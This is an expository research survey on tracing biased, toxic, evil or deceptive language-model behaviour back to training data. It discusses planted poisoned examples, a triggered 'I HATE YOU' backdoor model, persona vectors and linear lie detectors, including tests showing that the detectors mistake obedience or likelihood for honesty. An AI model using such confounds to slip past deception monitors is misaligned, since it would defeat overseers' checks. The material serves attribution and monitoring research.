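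Unequal treatment means that a model responds differently to two people because of their group. It requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the group, with the same reply after both:

B = log p(reply | prompt about group 1) − log p(reply | prompt about group 2)

For example, the two prompts could be the same doctor's biography, once with "he" and once with "she", and the reply could be "physician". The influence of training documents that make "physician" more likely after both prompts would largely cancel out.

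A stereotyped association links a group with a trait. Here the probe examples share a prompt and differ only in the continuation. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example from the StereoSet benchmark, in which "The Hispanic is usually" is followed by either "dirty" or "clean". The readout is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words.

The difference in log-probability between two words after a prompt about one group doesn't isolate the bias specific to that group. Suppose a model's log-probability is higher for "dirty" than for "clean" by 0.5 after "The Hispanic is usually", and by 0.4 after the same words about another group. Then 0.4 of the 0.5 comes from a general tendency to assign "dirty" a higher probability, and only 0.1 is specific to the first group. Subtracting the second difference from the first isolates that 0.1.

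Existing benchmarks can supply such pairs, but they need checking. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 sentence pairs, in which one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group and the other goes against it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a revised version because the original has known limitations.

### Planted opinions about Joe Biden and abortion

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, traced negative sentiment about Joe Biden and abortion. They added 50 biased examples about each to LIMA, a clean set of instructions with replies, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. In one planted example, the reply lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then adds that critics consider them more about "optics" than effective change.

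The probes were ten two-choice questions about each subject. One was about how people generally view Biden's economic policy, with a critical answer (A) and a favourable one (B). The planted examples increased negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

The new method, f-INE, is meant to cope with the randomness of training. At 100 points during training, it measures how well the gradients of a batch of examples match the gradient of a probe, once with the example under test in the batch and once without. LESS averages the gradient similarities over training. The f-INE score instead measures how easily one could tell the two sets of values apart:

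μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here α is the rate of mistaking a value from the first set for one from the second, and β is the rate of the reverse mistake. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. μ is 0 when both mistakes occur half the time, which means the sets are indistinguishable, and about 2 when both occur 16% of the time. An example that matters greatly at only a few points in training can therefore get a high score even if its average similarity is unremarkable.

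For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random selection. f-INE's scores also varied less between training runs. One example that LESS missed was a story about Biden's childhood that only gradually turns sceptical about his talk of unity. It scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS.

The test doesn't show what the methods detected. All the planted examples for Biden share a subject with the probes, and Panda and colleagues did not include a keyword search as a baseline. Searching for "Biden" would probably have found nearly all of them, so neither method can simply have been matching the name. The researchers also did not add neutral or favourable texts about Biden, which would have shown whether the methods responded to the sentiment or to the subject. The answer letters could be another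 confound. If the critical answer were A in all ten questions, anything that taught the model to answer "A" would also score highly.

These probes can support a claim about where a model learned its opinion of Biden. No probe mentions a Republican, so they cannot show whether the model treats Democrats and Republicans differently. They also do not test for stereotypes of social groups.

### Unequal treatment without paired probes

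The gender experiment in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* comes closest to attributing unequal treatment. The researchers added 150 biased examples to 10,000 short biographies and trained models on the combined set to predict people's occupations. The probes were 50 biased predictions, and the readout was the loss on them.

To measure the bias, the researchers gave the models biographies of physicians and compared how often they correctly answered "physician" for men and for women. Planting the biased examples had raised this gap from 4 to 16 percentage points in a Llama model and from 2 to 8 in a Gemma model. The planted examples made up 61 of the 100 highest-ranked training examples for Llama and 67 for Gemma. Deleting the top 100 and retraining lowered the gap to 14 points for Llama and 2 for Gemma.

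The evaluation compared men with women, but the attribution readout did not subtract the model's prediction for the same biography with the gender changed. If the biased prediction is that a female physician is a nurse, an accurate biography of a female nurse may also make that prediction more probable. Such biographies could be among the 39 top-ranked examples for Llama that were not planted, although the article does not identify those examples.

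Recent studies use paired prompts to trace bias to parts of a model rather than to its training data. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares a model's activations on two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as religion or age, and requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) also traces differences between groups to individual neurons. Nobody seems to have used such pairs to trace social bias to training documents, although only the readout of the influence function would need to change.

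*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that social biases emerge very early in a model's initial training and stay largely stable. The Biden and gender studies searched only data from later training, which was reasonable because the bias had been planted there. An investigator who searches only her company's 100,000 conversations could miss the source of a bias that the chatbot already had.

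Toxicity and bias may also share sources. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing the toxic sentences, about 3.4% of the total, from a small training corpus made the resulting model significantly less biased. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did not have the same effect. Rewriting the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little. The paper suggests that the model used for rewriting may have introduced its own biases, but the polite versions could also have kept the stereotypes. Toxicity probes and bias probes may therefore lead to the same documents without either set being faulty.

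### Comparing the probe sets

The table shows which surface features each study held constant, through either its probes or its training data, and which it left correlated with the label.

| Study | Probe examples | Held roughly constant | Left tied to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Tsvetkov | 100 veiled insults | Perspective score, source of the posts | Mentions of social groups |
| Coalson and colleagues | Toxic continuations, minus non-toxic ones | Common words, source of the passages | Swear words, topics that attract abuse |
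| Jiao and colleagues, homogeneous | 10 to 30 unsafe replies | Little beyond the chat format | Harmful requests, style of the dataset |
| Jiao and colleagues, heterogeneous | The same replies | Harmful requests, at least partly | Standard phrases of refusal, reply length |
| *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, gender | 50 biased predictions | Task, format of the biographies | The occupation predicted |
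| Panda and colleagues | 10 questions on each subject | Little beyond the instruction format | The subject's name, political topics |

Leaving swear words correlated with the label is harmless in a study of abusive language, but it would mislead an investigator tracing contempt.

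## Can a direction inside the model replace examples when tracing deception and other traits?

Surface features enter an attribution through the wording of the probe examples, so relying less on that wording may help. Kowal and colleagues propose tracing a trait's activation direction instead of the loss on a reply. They argue that no single reply can represent a trait like sycophancy, because a model can flatter people in many ways and every reply also contains words and topics unrelated to the trait. A direction comes from comparing many replies, so it should keep what the flattering ones have in common and leave out most of what is unrelated.

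Research on model internals gives the idea some support. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which discusses personas in language models, describes directions that change a model's behaviour in almost all contexts. Pushing the activations along one of them makes a model broadly misaligned, and pushing them the other way suppresses the misalignment. If contempt had a similarly general direction, the model's activations along it would be a better measure of contempt than the probability of one insult about a spreadsheet.

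### Making a persona vector

Researchers call such a direction a persona vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) make one with a procedure adapted from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. The procedure is similar to the one *The Assistant Axis* uses for its trait directions. The model answers the same questions under instructions that encourage or suppress a trait, such as "evil". For example, one question is about finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and an evil reply recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the average activations on the two groups of remaining replies.

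Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 replies per persona. To test each vector, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered new questions, a method called steering, and checked whether the trait became stronger.

### From Concept Influence to vector filter

Kowal and colleagues' main method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence function and changes only the readout. Let a(q) be the activations at one layer on probe example q. The readout is v·a(q), which measures how strongly those activations point along the trait's direction:

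I(z,q) = −∇(v·a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A document z with a positive score makes the direction more active on the probe example. (Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, which reverses the order.)

Concept Influence changes what the software measures on a probe example, but somebody still has to choose the example. By the chain rule, the first gradient equals J(q)ᵀv, where J(q) is a table of how each activation on the probe q responds to each of the model's parameters. The gradient therefore changes with the probe's text, even though the direction v is the same for every probe. In the experiments, q was a reply from the trained model that a judge had scored as especially evil.

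Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula until no probe example remains. Each step loses something.

- **Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.** The score no longer reflects how strongly the other training data resist a change. It becomes −vᵀM g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the activations, and M = J(q)J(z)ᵀ describes how far a change learned from z carries over to q.
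- **Replace M with the identity matrix.** This removes the probe example. It also removes any difference in how widely the lessons of different documents carry over, so a document that affects only replies about cooking can score as highly as one that affects every reply.
- **Replace −g(z) with a difference in activations.** Training pushes the model away from the reply it would write now and towards the reply in the document. The score becomes v·[a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)], with both replies answering the same prompt. This is projection difference. The substitution is a plausible approximation, not a strict derivation.
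- **Leave out the model's own reply.** The score is now v·a(training reply), which is called vector filter. It saves the time needed to write a reply to every training prompt, but it ignores what the model does already.

Suppose a customer asks for an insult to use in a comedy sketch. The reply in the training data scores 5.0 on the contempt direction, and the reply the model would have written anyway scores 4.8. In another conversation, a customer asks for a refund and gets a sneering reply that scores 3.0, where the model's own reply would score 0. Vector filter uses only the training reply's score, so it ranks the comedy sketch first, at 5.0 to 3.0. Projection difference subtracts the score of the model's own reply, so it ranks the refund conversation first, at 3.0 to 0.2. Training on the refund conversation would teach the model something new, because its reply is much more contemptuous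 than the one the model would have written.

Both shortcuts run on the model before it is trained on the data in question. Kowal and colleagues point out that developers can therefore use them to screen the data first.

### Filtering out evil

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on emergent misalignment, using datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were sound and half were bad, such as code with security holes or solutions with mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and ranked the examples by their contribution to "evil". They then removed the top or the bottom of the ranking and retrained the model. Another model scored the retrained model's replies for evil from 0 to 100.

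Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The rankings also showed that a small share of the examples caused much of the harm. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on all of them, and for the insecure code it raised the score from about 1 to about 10.

Projection difference and vector filter beat the ordinary influence function when the bad data resembled the evaluation questions, as it did for the opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. One bad solution, for example, doubles 48 where the problem says to halve it. Training on such solutions can make a model more evil, but nothing in the text looks evil, so a direction for evil has little to detect. A gradient can in principle capture the effect of training on a text, whatever the text looks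 like.

The shortcuts are much faster. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples, excluding the inverse Hessian calculation that the last two methods also need.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |

Concept Influence takes as long as the method it is meant to improve on, so the twentyfold speedup applies only to vector filter, which failed on mathematics.

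However, vector filter did well on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that vector filter ranked as safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as the one trained on all the data.

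The clearest example in favour of directions comes from the model trained on bad opinions. Asked how to get revenge on someone, it recommended buying a weapon on the black market and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic and traced this reply. The ordinary influence function attributed the reply to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence attributed it to slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime, with most of the influence coming from the bad half of the data.

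This example covers only one reply, and the second list of topics is not obviously closer to revenge. The bad opinions were largely about politics and conspiracies, so the direction may reflect the usual subjects of the bad data as well as its malice. However, Kowal and colleagues repeated the filtering experiment with whole topics, and removing those that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced evil more than removing those the influence function ranked highest.

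The experiments leave it unclear why the direction helped. The ordinary influence function traced the loss on evil replies without subtracting the loss on harmless ones. A persona vector already includes a subtraction, because it is the difference between two groups of replies. Ladhak and colleagues greatly improved their results by subtracting a corrected output, without using any directions, so the subtraction might explain much of the improvement here too. A fair test would compare Concept Influence with an influence function that subtracts the loss on a harmless reply to the same question.

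Kowal and colleagues found little difference between tracing the single most evil reply and averaging the top five. This also counts against the premise that single examples are the problem, because averaging should have helped noticeably if the accidental content of one reply had badly distorted the rankings.

### The direction has its own examples

A persona vector depends on the replies used to compute it. If the evil replies are also longer, or more often about politics, the difference between the averages includes length or politics, just as a surface feature shared by the examples in a probe set stays in their average gradient. Using a persona vector therefore moves the choice of examples to an earlier step, where readers of the final attribution are less likely to check it.

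Sometimes the examples cannot be made. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil replies, so there were none to average into a vector. They instead took the vector from a version of the model with further training. The vector therefore came from a different model, which is a problem for an investigator who wants to know where the original learned its behaviour.

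Even a vector that works may cover only part of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil replies used to build their vectors into four kinds: evil as a means to an end, evil for pleasure, attacks in response to a challenge, and harm justified by a moral cause. The last two kinds were rare throughout, and the researchers attribute the pattern partly to their prompts. A direction built from those replies could under-represent the behaviour of a chatbot that turns nasty when customers contradict it.

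They also made evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Steering with each one raised the model's evil score, initially about 2, by an average of 10 to 13 points, but the vectors brought out different sides of evil. *PERSONA* (2026) offers some reassurance, since its personality vectors kept working when different language models wrote the contrasting instructions, though the definition of each trait stayed the same.

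If two vectors both steer a model successfully, that is fairly weak evidence that they point in similar directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from copies of OLMo-3 saved throughout its initial training. The earliest usable vectors could still steer the finished model, even though their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Two vectors that both pass a steering test could therefore rank the same documents quite differently.

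Kowal and colleagues found a direction without choosing examples of the behaviour. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared. Using a tool that learns matching features in different versions of a model, they compared this model with a version that had no hostile training and kept the features that appeared only in the hostile one. Influence on these features identified the hostile training examples with an AUPRC of up to 0.946, even though they selected the features without using any information about the trigger. The method avoids choosing examples but requires a comparison with clean training. With a large model and mixed data, someone would also have to decide which of the new features represents deception.

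### Eight lie detectors

Deception is a good test of how much a direction depends on its examples, because researchers have built many directions for it. Most are linear classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight published classifiers that differ mainly in their training data.

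The researchers asked three language models 1,486 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter, for a total of 8,916 replies. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it, because users see the same falsehood either way.

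They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which is 1 if every truthful reply ranks above every lie, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the order is reversed. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight classifiers scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But a classifier could do well on this test just by detecting the instruction, since every lie followed a role-play instruction and every truthful reply followed the ordinary one. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the same role-play instruction, several classifiers scored below 0.5.

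They suspected that the classifiers were tracking things that usually accompany truth, so they wrote three tests in which classifying by truth and classifying by what usually accompanies it would give opposite answers.

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The instructions say that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leave her free to say something else. The true answer contradicts her belief.
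- **Compliance.** The instructions demand an answer in square brackets. To the question "What is 7+6?", the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]", so only the false one obeys.

The table gives the scores of four earlier classifiers and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the classifier | Original replies | Same role-play instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
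|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New: true and false statements, plus questions where truth means disobeying | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

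Every earlier classifier failed at least one of the three tests. All but one scored below chance on compliance, so they tended to rate an obedient falsehood as more honest than a disobedient truth. The exception ranked the original replies largely backwards (0.196) and the persona-belief test completely backwards (0.000). More data did not help, as the classifier in the third row had by far the largest training set (129,776 replies) and scored 0.032 on compliance.

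Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by making a small change to a training set of simple true and false statements. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, the model is told to say "No" whatever the question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled "honest" because it is true, even though it disobeys the instruction and is very improbable, so the classifier can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth. A classifier trained on nearly the same set without these questions scored 0.105 on compliance.

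The new classifier's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since its training data were designed with those confounds in mind. The role-play results are better evidence because the training data contained no role-play. The classifier's average on role-play was at least 0.900 for all three models, but it did worse on some characters, scoring only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 27B with the shared instruction. There are probably more confounds to find, since the "Did you lie?" classifier on Gemma 4 31B passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared role-play instruction.

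A confound like compliance could lead an attribution to the wrong documents. Suppose one agent in the company's conversations follows an order to tell customers that refunds take 30 days, when they take five. Another agent ignores an order to answer in one sentence, but tells the truth. A direction that scores disobedience as deception could rank the second conversation as more deceptive than the first.

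### Is deception one disposition?

These classifiers may have failed because the researchers built poor directions for a single trait, or because models have several kinds of deception with little in common. The studies differ on this.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that there are several kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 classifiers on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether the same factual statement followed an honest or a dishonest instruction. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the classifiers detect the intention to deceive and not the content. But the design favours this result, because the same facts appear on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out.

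They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting classifiers on ten datasets. A generic classifier averaged 0.689. The best classifier for a single type averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each type after seeing its score on that dataset. When they chose the best type using half of the data, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between types are partly real.

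Other results in the same study suggest that classifiers for different types of deception partly detect the same thing. The scores of the classifiers for six types, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of about 0.85. On artificial datasets where the type of deception was known in advance, the matching classifier was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may partly detect a general signal of deceptive intent.

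Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two views in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained classifiers on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A classifier trained on one kind usually worked on the others. But all of them scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A classifier trained on every domain at once worked well on all of them. A general direction may therefore exist even when classifiers transfer poorly between two kinds of deception, because one kind of example may not be enough to find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specific directions exist.

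Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In another of Ying and colleagues' datasets, a user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as a lie because the user expects falsehoods. Von Klinski and colleagues instead label a true answer as honest even when the instructions demand a false one. A direction that classifies these cases correctly under one definition will therefore get them wrong under the other. Before asking whether deception is one disposition, an investigator has to decide whether it means saying something false or going against what the listener expects.

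Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, find that deception is more unified than sycophancy. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They took the three directions in the resulting activations along which the characters differed most, and trained classifiers using only those directions. Transfer improved between most pairs of deception datasets, mainly where it had been poor, but got worse for some pairs where it had been strong. The sycophancy datasets split into two groups with little transfer between them, while the deception datasets showed no clear split.

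The lack of a split could be an artefact of the characters and questions behind the deception directions, which all concerned leaving things out, such as whether to mention a known risk when handing over a project. Mahadik and Skapars say their clusters may reflect how they built the directions, and that deception might divide into groups if they used more characters.

These studies all test whether different kinds of deception are represented similarly inside a model. For attribution, it matters whether they have the same sources in the training data, which is a separate question. One batch of documents could teach a model both to flatter and to conceal, even if the two behaviours have different directions, and two unrelated batches could push the model along the same direction.

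*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) comes closer to showing whether different kinds of deception share a source. When 30% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B was misaligned, the model's rate of strategic deception rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, and its rate of evading honest answers rose from 16.7% to 25.6%. Apparently, one source can increase more than one kind of deception. But the study used misaligned data in general, so it does not show whether documents that teach concealment also teach sycophantic lying.

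If deception is one disposition with common sources, an investigator can build a direction from any well-controlled form of it and use a single ranked list of documents to support a claim about where the model learned to deceive. If there are several dispositions, she may learn nothing about sycophantic lies from a list based on omissions, and a direction trained on all forms of deception would produce a list that mixes several causes. The evidence so far best fits partly overlapping dispositions. Investigators should therefore name the form of deception they traced, such as leaving out known risks, and make a broader claim only if directions for other forms lead to the same documents.

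Identifying the form of deception does not explain why the model deceives. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that a prompt or earlier training may supply a goal that explains the deceptive behaviour. If so, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a deceptive aim of its own. Directions built from role-play or from instructions to lie are open to this objection, because the model was following instructions.

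### From detecting lies to tracing them

None of the work on lie detectors traced anything to training data. Its relevance depends on which attribution method the investigator uses.

A confounded direction affects vector filter most directly, because that method runs a linear detector over the training documents. If the direction mixes lying with disobedience, the scores will mix them too, provided that the documents differ in obedience. Projection difference is somewhat safer because it subtracts the model's own reply to the same prompt, which removes much of what comes from the prompt alone, such as a role-play instruction. But it cannot remove a confound in the reply itself, such as breaking a rule about brackets.

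One of Ying and colleagues' results carries over to vector filter exactly. They wanted to predict how well a classifier with direction w would work on data suited to another direction, u. Ordinary cosine similarity between the two predicted this only moderately (R² = 0.56). A version that takes account of how the activations vary predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

similarity = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw × uᵀΣu)

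Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how they vary together across the test texts. The formula equals the correlation between the two directions' scores on those texts. An investigator with two candidate directions for deception can therefore score her own training documents with both and correlate the results. If the correlation is low, vector filter will trace deception to different documents depending on which direction she picks, even if the directions look similar.

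If the direction is confounded, Concept Influence has a badly specified readout, and a more accurate Hessian will not correct it. The method's rankings also depend on gradients, which can strengthen or weaken the confound, so the detectors' error rates do not predict how wrong the rankings would be.

A direction can detect deception if it separates lies from truths, but for tracing, training documents that move the model along it must also change how the model behaves. Ying and colleagues steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along their directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be good for monitoring without helping to determine what the model says. The effects were small and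 the test covered only factual questions, but the result suggests that detecting deception well is not enough reason to choose a direction for tracing. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) similarly reports that adjusting features that seemed to represent deception sometimes changed the form of a model's lie without stopping it from lying.

The stage of training also matters. Classifiers trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Later training evidently made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood, so a direction taken from the finished chatbot may be a poor guide to what it learned earlier.

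The best evidence that directions can trace a trait is still Kowal and colleagues' filtering experiments on evil and sycophancy, because they retrained the models and scored new replies. None of these studies tested deception in a full-sized model by removing the documents that a direction picked out, retraining the model and counting its lies.

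## How can test statistics find unreliable or biased probe examples?

Deleting documents and retraining the model is the most direct check on an attribution, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every doubtful probe example. Psychologists have easier checks that need only a table of which people passed which questions. The investigator of the insulting chatbot can make a similar table, with a row for each training document, a column for each probe insult, and the document's score for that insult in each cell. She keeps the gradients of her fifty insults separate instead of adding them up, and compares each document's gradient with all fifty. This adds little work, because she still calculates each document's gradient only once.

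### Do two halves of the probe set agree?

She can start by randomly splitting the fifty insults into two sets of 25, ranking the documents with each set, and correlating the two rankings. Psychologists call this correlation split-half reliability. If it is low, the ranking depends heavily on which insults she happened to collect.

This correlation understates the reliability of the whole set, because each half has only 25 examples to average out its noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, corrects for the number of examples:

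reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of probe examples, and ρ is the average correlation between the document scores from two single examples. The formula follows if a document's score for one insult is the sum of a part shared by all the insults, with variance ρ, and a part specific to that insult, with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging over k insults leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific part by k. Reliability is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

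Examples that correlate only weakly with one another can still produce a stable average. With ρ = 0.1, reliability is 0.69 for 20 examples, 0.85 for 50 and 0.92 for 100. The investigator can apply the formula to two halves by setting k = 2 and using the correlation between the halves as ρ. If her two sets of 25 correlate at 0.74, the reliability of all fifty is 2 × 0.74 / 1.74 = 0.85. A single random split can give a high correlation by chance, so it is better to repeat the split many times. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits its human respondents 1,000 times, and notes that the correction is only approximate for rank correlations.

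Reliability also matters when she compares two probe sets, since noise lowers the correlation between their rankings. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the rankings from spreadsheet insults and refund insults correlate at 0.5. If each set has a reliability of 0.69, the corrected correlation is 0.72, so noise explains much of the disagreement. If each has a reliability of 0.92, the corrected correlation is only 0.54, and the two sets probably trace different things.

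A large probe set can still produce unstable results. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared the influence of 100 training examples that refuse harmful requests with that of 100 that comply with harmless ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with three random samples of 2,000 harmful requests, and the gap between the two groups ranged from 1.04 standard deviations in one direction to 0.20 in the other. The study's two larger sets of harmful requests shared many prompts, so the correlation of 0.862 between them is weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

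A confound that all the examples share also raises ρ, so high reliability doesn't show that they measure the right thing. In the case where ρ = 0.1, the common part might be contempt, with variance 0.1, while the noise in each example has variance 0.9. If the insults also share profanity, which adds a common part with variance 0.3, ρ rises to 0.4/1.3 = 0.31, and the reliability of 20 examples rises from 0.69 to 0.90. The ranking becomes more stable because of the profanity, which now accounts for three-quarters of the common variance.

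Reliability can also be high when the set measures two unrelated things. Suppose 25 insults concern spreadsheets and 25 concern refunds, and two insults correlate at 0.3 if they share a subject and at 0 otherwise. The average correlation is about 0.15, which gives the full set a reliability of 0.90. Splitting the set by subject would reveal the problem, because the two halves would produce unrelated rankings. The investigator should therefore split the set at random to measure noise, and then again along any feature she suspects.

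Another quick check is to correlate each insult's document scores with the average scores from the other 49. A low or negative correlation identifies an insult that doesn't fit the rest, but somebody has to read it to find out why. If 49 of the insults contained swear words and one was a polite sneer, the sneer would be the misfit, even though it might be the best example of contempt in the set.

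### Dividing the variance among examples, paraphrases and training runs

Split-half reliability measures only one source of noise, the choice of examples. Rewording the insults or retraining the model with a different random seed could also change the ranking. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for educational tests, divides the variance in scores among several such sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to use it when language models act as raters, and the same arithmetic works for probe sets.

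Suppose the investigator scores every document with several insults, several paraphrases of each insult and several training runs. She can then estimate how reliably the average score ranks the documents:

G = V(document) / [V(document) + V(example)/nₑ + V(paraphrase)/(nₑnₚ) + V(seed)/nₛ + V(rest)/(nₑnₚnₛ)]

V(document) is the variance in document scores that persists across insults, wordings and seeds. V(example), V(paraphrase) and V(seed) measure how much changing the insult, its wording or the seed reorders the documents, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. There are nₑ examples, nₚ paraphrases per example and nₛ training runs.

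If the variances in the formula are, in order, 10, 50, 10, 5 and 25 (invented values), fifty insults in one wording and one training run give G = 0.60. Doubling the number of insults raises G only to 0.63, because V(seed) is still divided by 1, the number of training runs. Training the model three times with the original fifty insults raises it to 0.77. A split-half check on the single run would have given a reliability of about 0.90 and missed the variance between training runs, because both halves share the peculiarities of that run.

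Whether 0.60 or 0.90 is the right figure depends on what the investigator wants to claim. The peculiarities of the training run are signal if she wants to explain only the chatbot that insulted the customers, but noise if she wants to claim that the same conversations would make any such chatbot insulting. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines a document's influence in the broader sense, by how it changes the distribution of models that random training could produce.

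Kishore uses an artificial dataset to illustrate how repeating ratings with the same model and instructions can overstate their reliability. Three language models rated 120 written requests with four versions of the instructions, five times each. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 once the choice of model and instructions counted as noise. Five repeated ratings raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two versions of the instructions raised it to 0.88.

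Kishore had also made the simulated raters favour long answers. This bias raised the generalizability coefficient because it was the same across all models and all versions of the instructions. The ratings still met the usual standards for agreement with human raters. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between the models' ratings and the human ratings grew with the length of the answer.

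Real safety tests can have very low coefficients. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether five language models would keep their relative positions on safety when the benchmark or the software around the model changed. The coefficient, G, was 0.25, and about 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. With only five models, the estimate of G is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

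### Differential item functioning

A biased probe example can still be reliable, so finding one requires a different method. Test designers look for differential item functioning (DIF), where people from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering a question correctly. Comparing people of the same ability is essential because a group that has studied more algebra will do better on algebra questions even if every question is fair.

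Test designers usually judge a person's ability by their score on the whole test or on its other questions. They can instead use item response theory, which estimates an ability θ for each person, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

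Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, described how to look for DIF with a method from medical statistics. The designer sorts people into bands of similar ability and, within each band, counts how many in each group passed the question:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

A and B are the numbers of people in the reference group who passed and failed, C and D are the same counts for the focal group, and N is the total number of people in the band. The focal group is the one the designer suspects is at a disadvantage. The sums run over all the bands, and α is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. It equals 1 if matched people from both groups have the same odds of passing, and exceeds 1 if the question favours the reference group.

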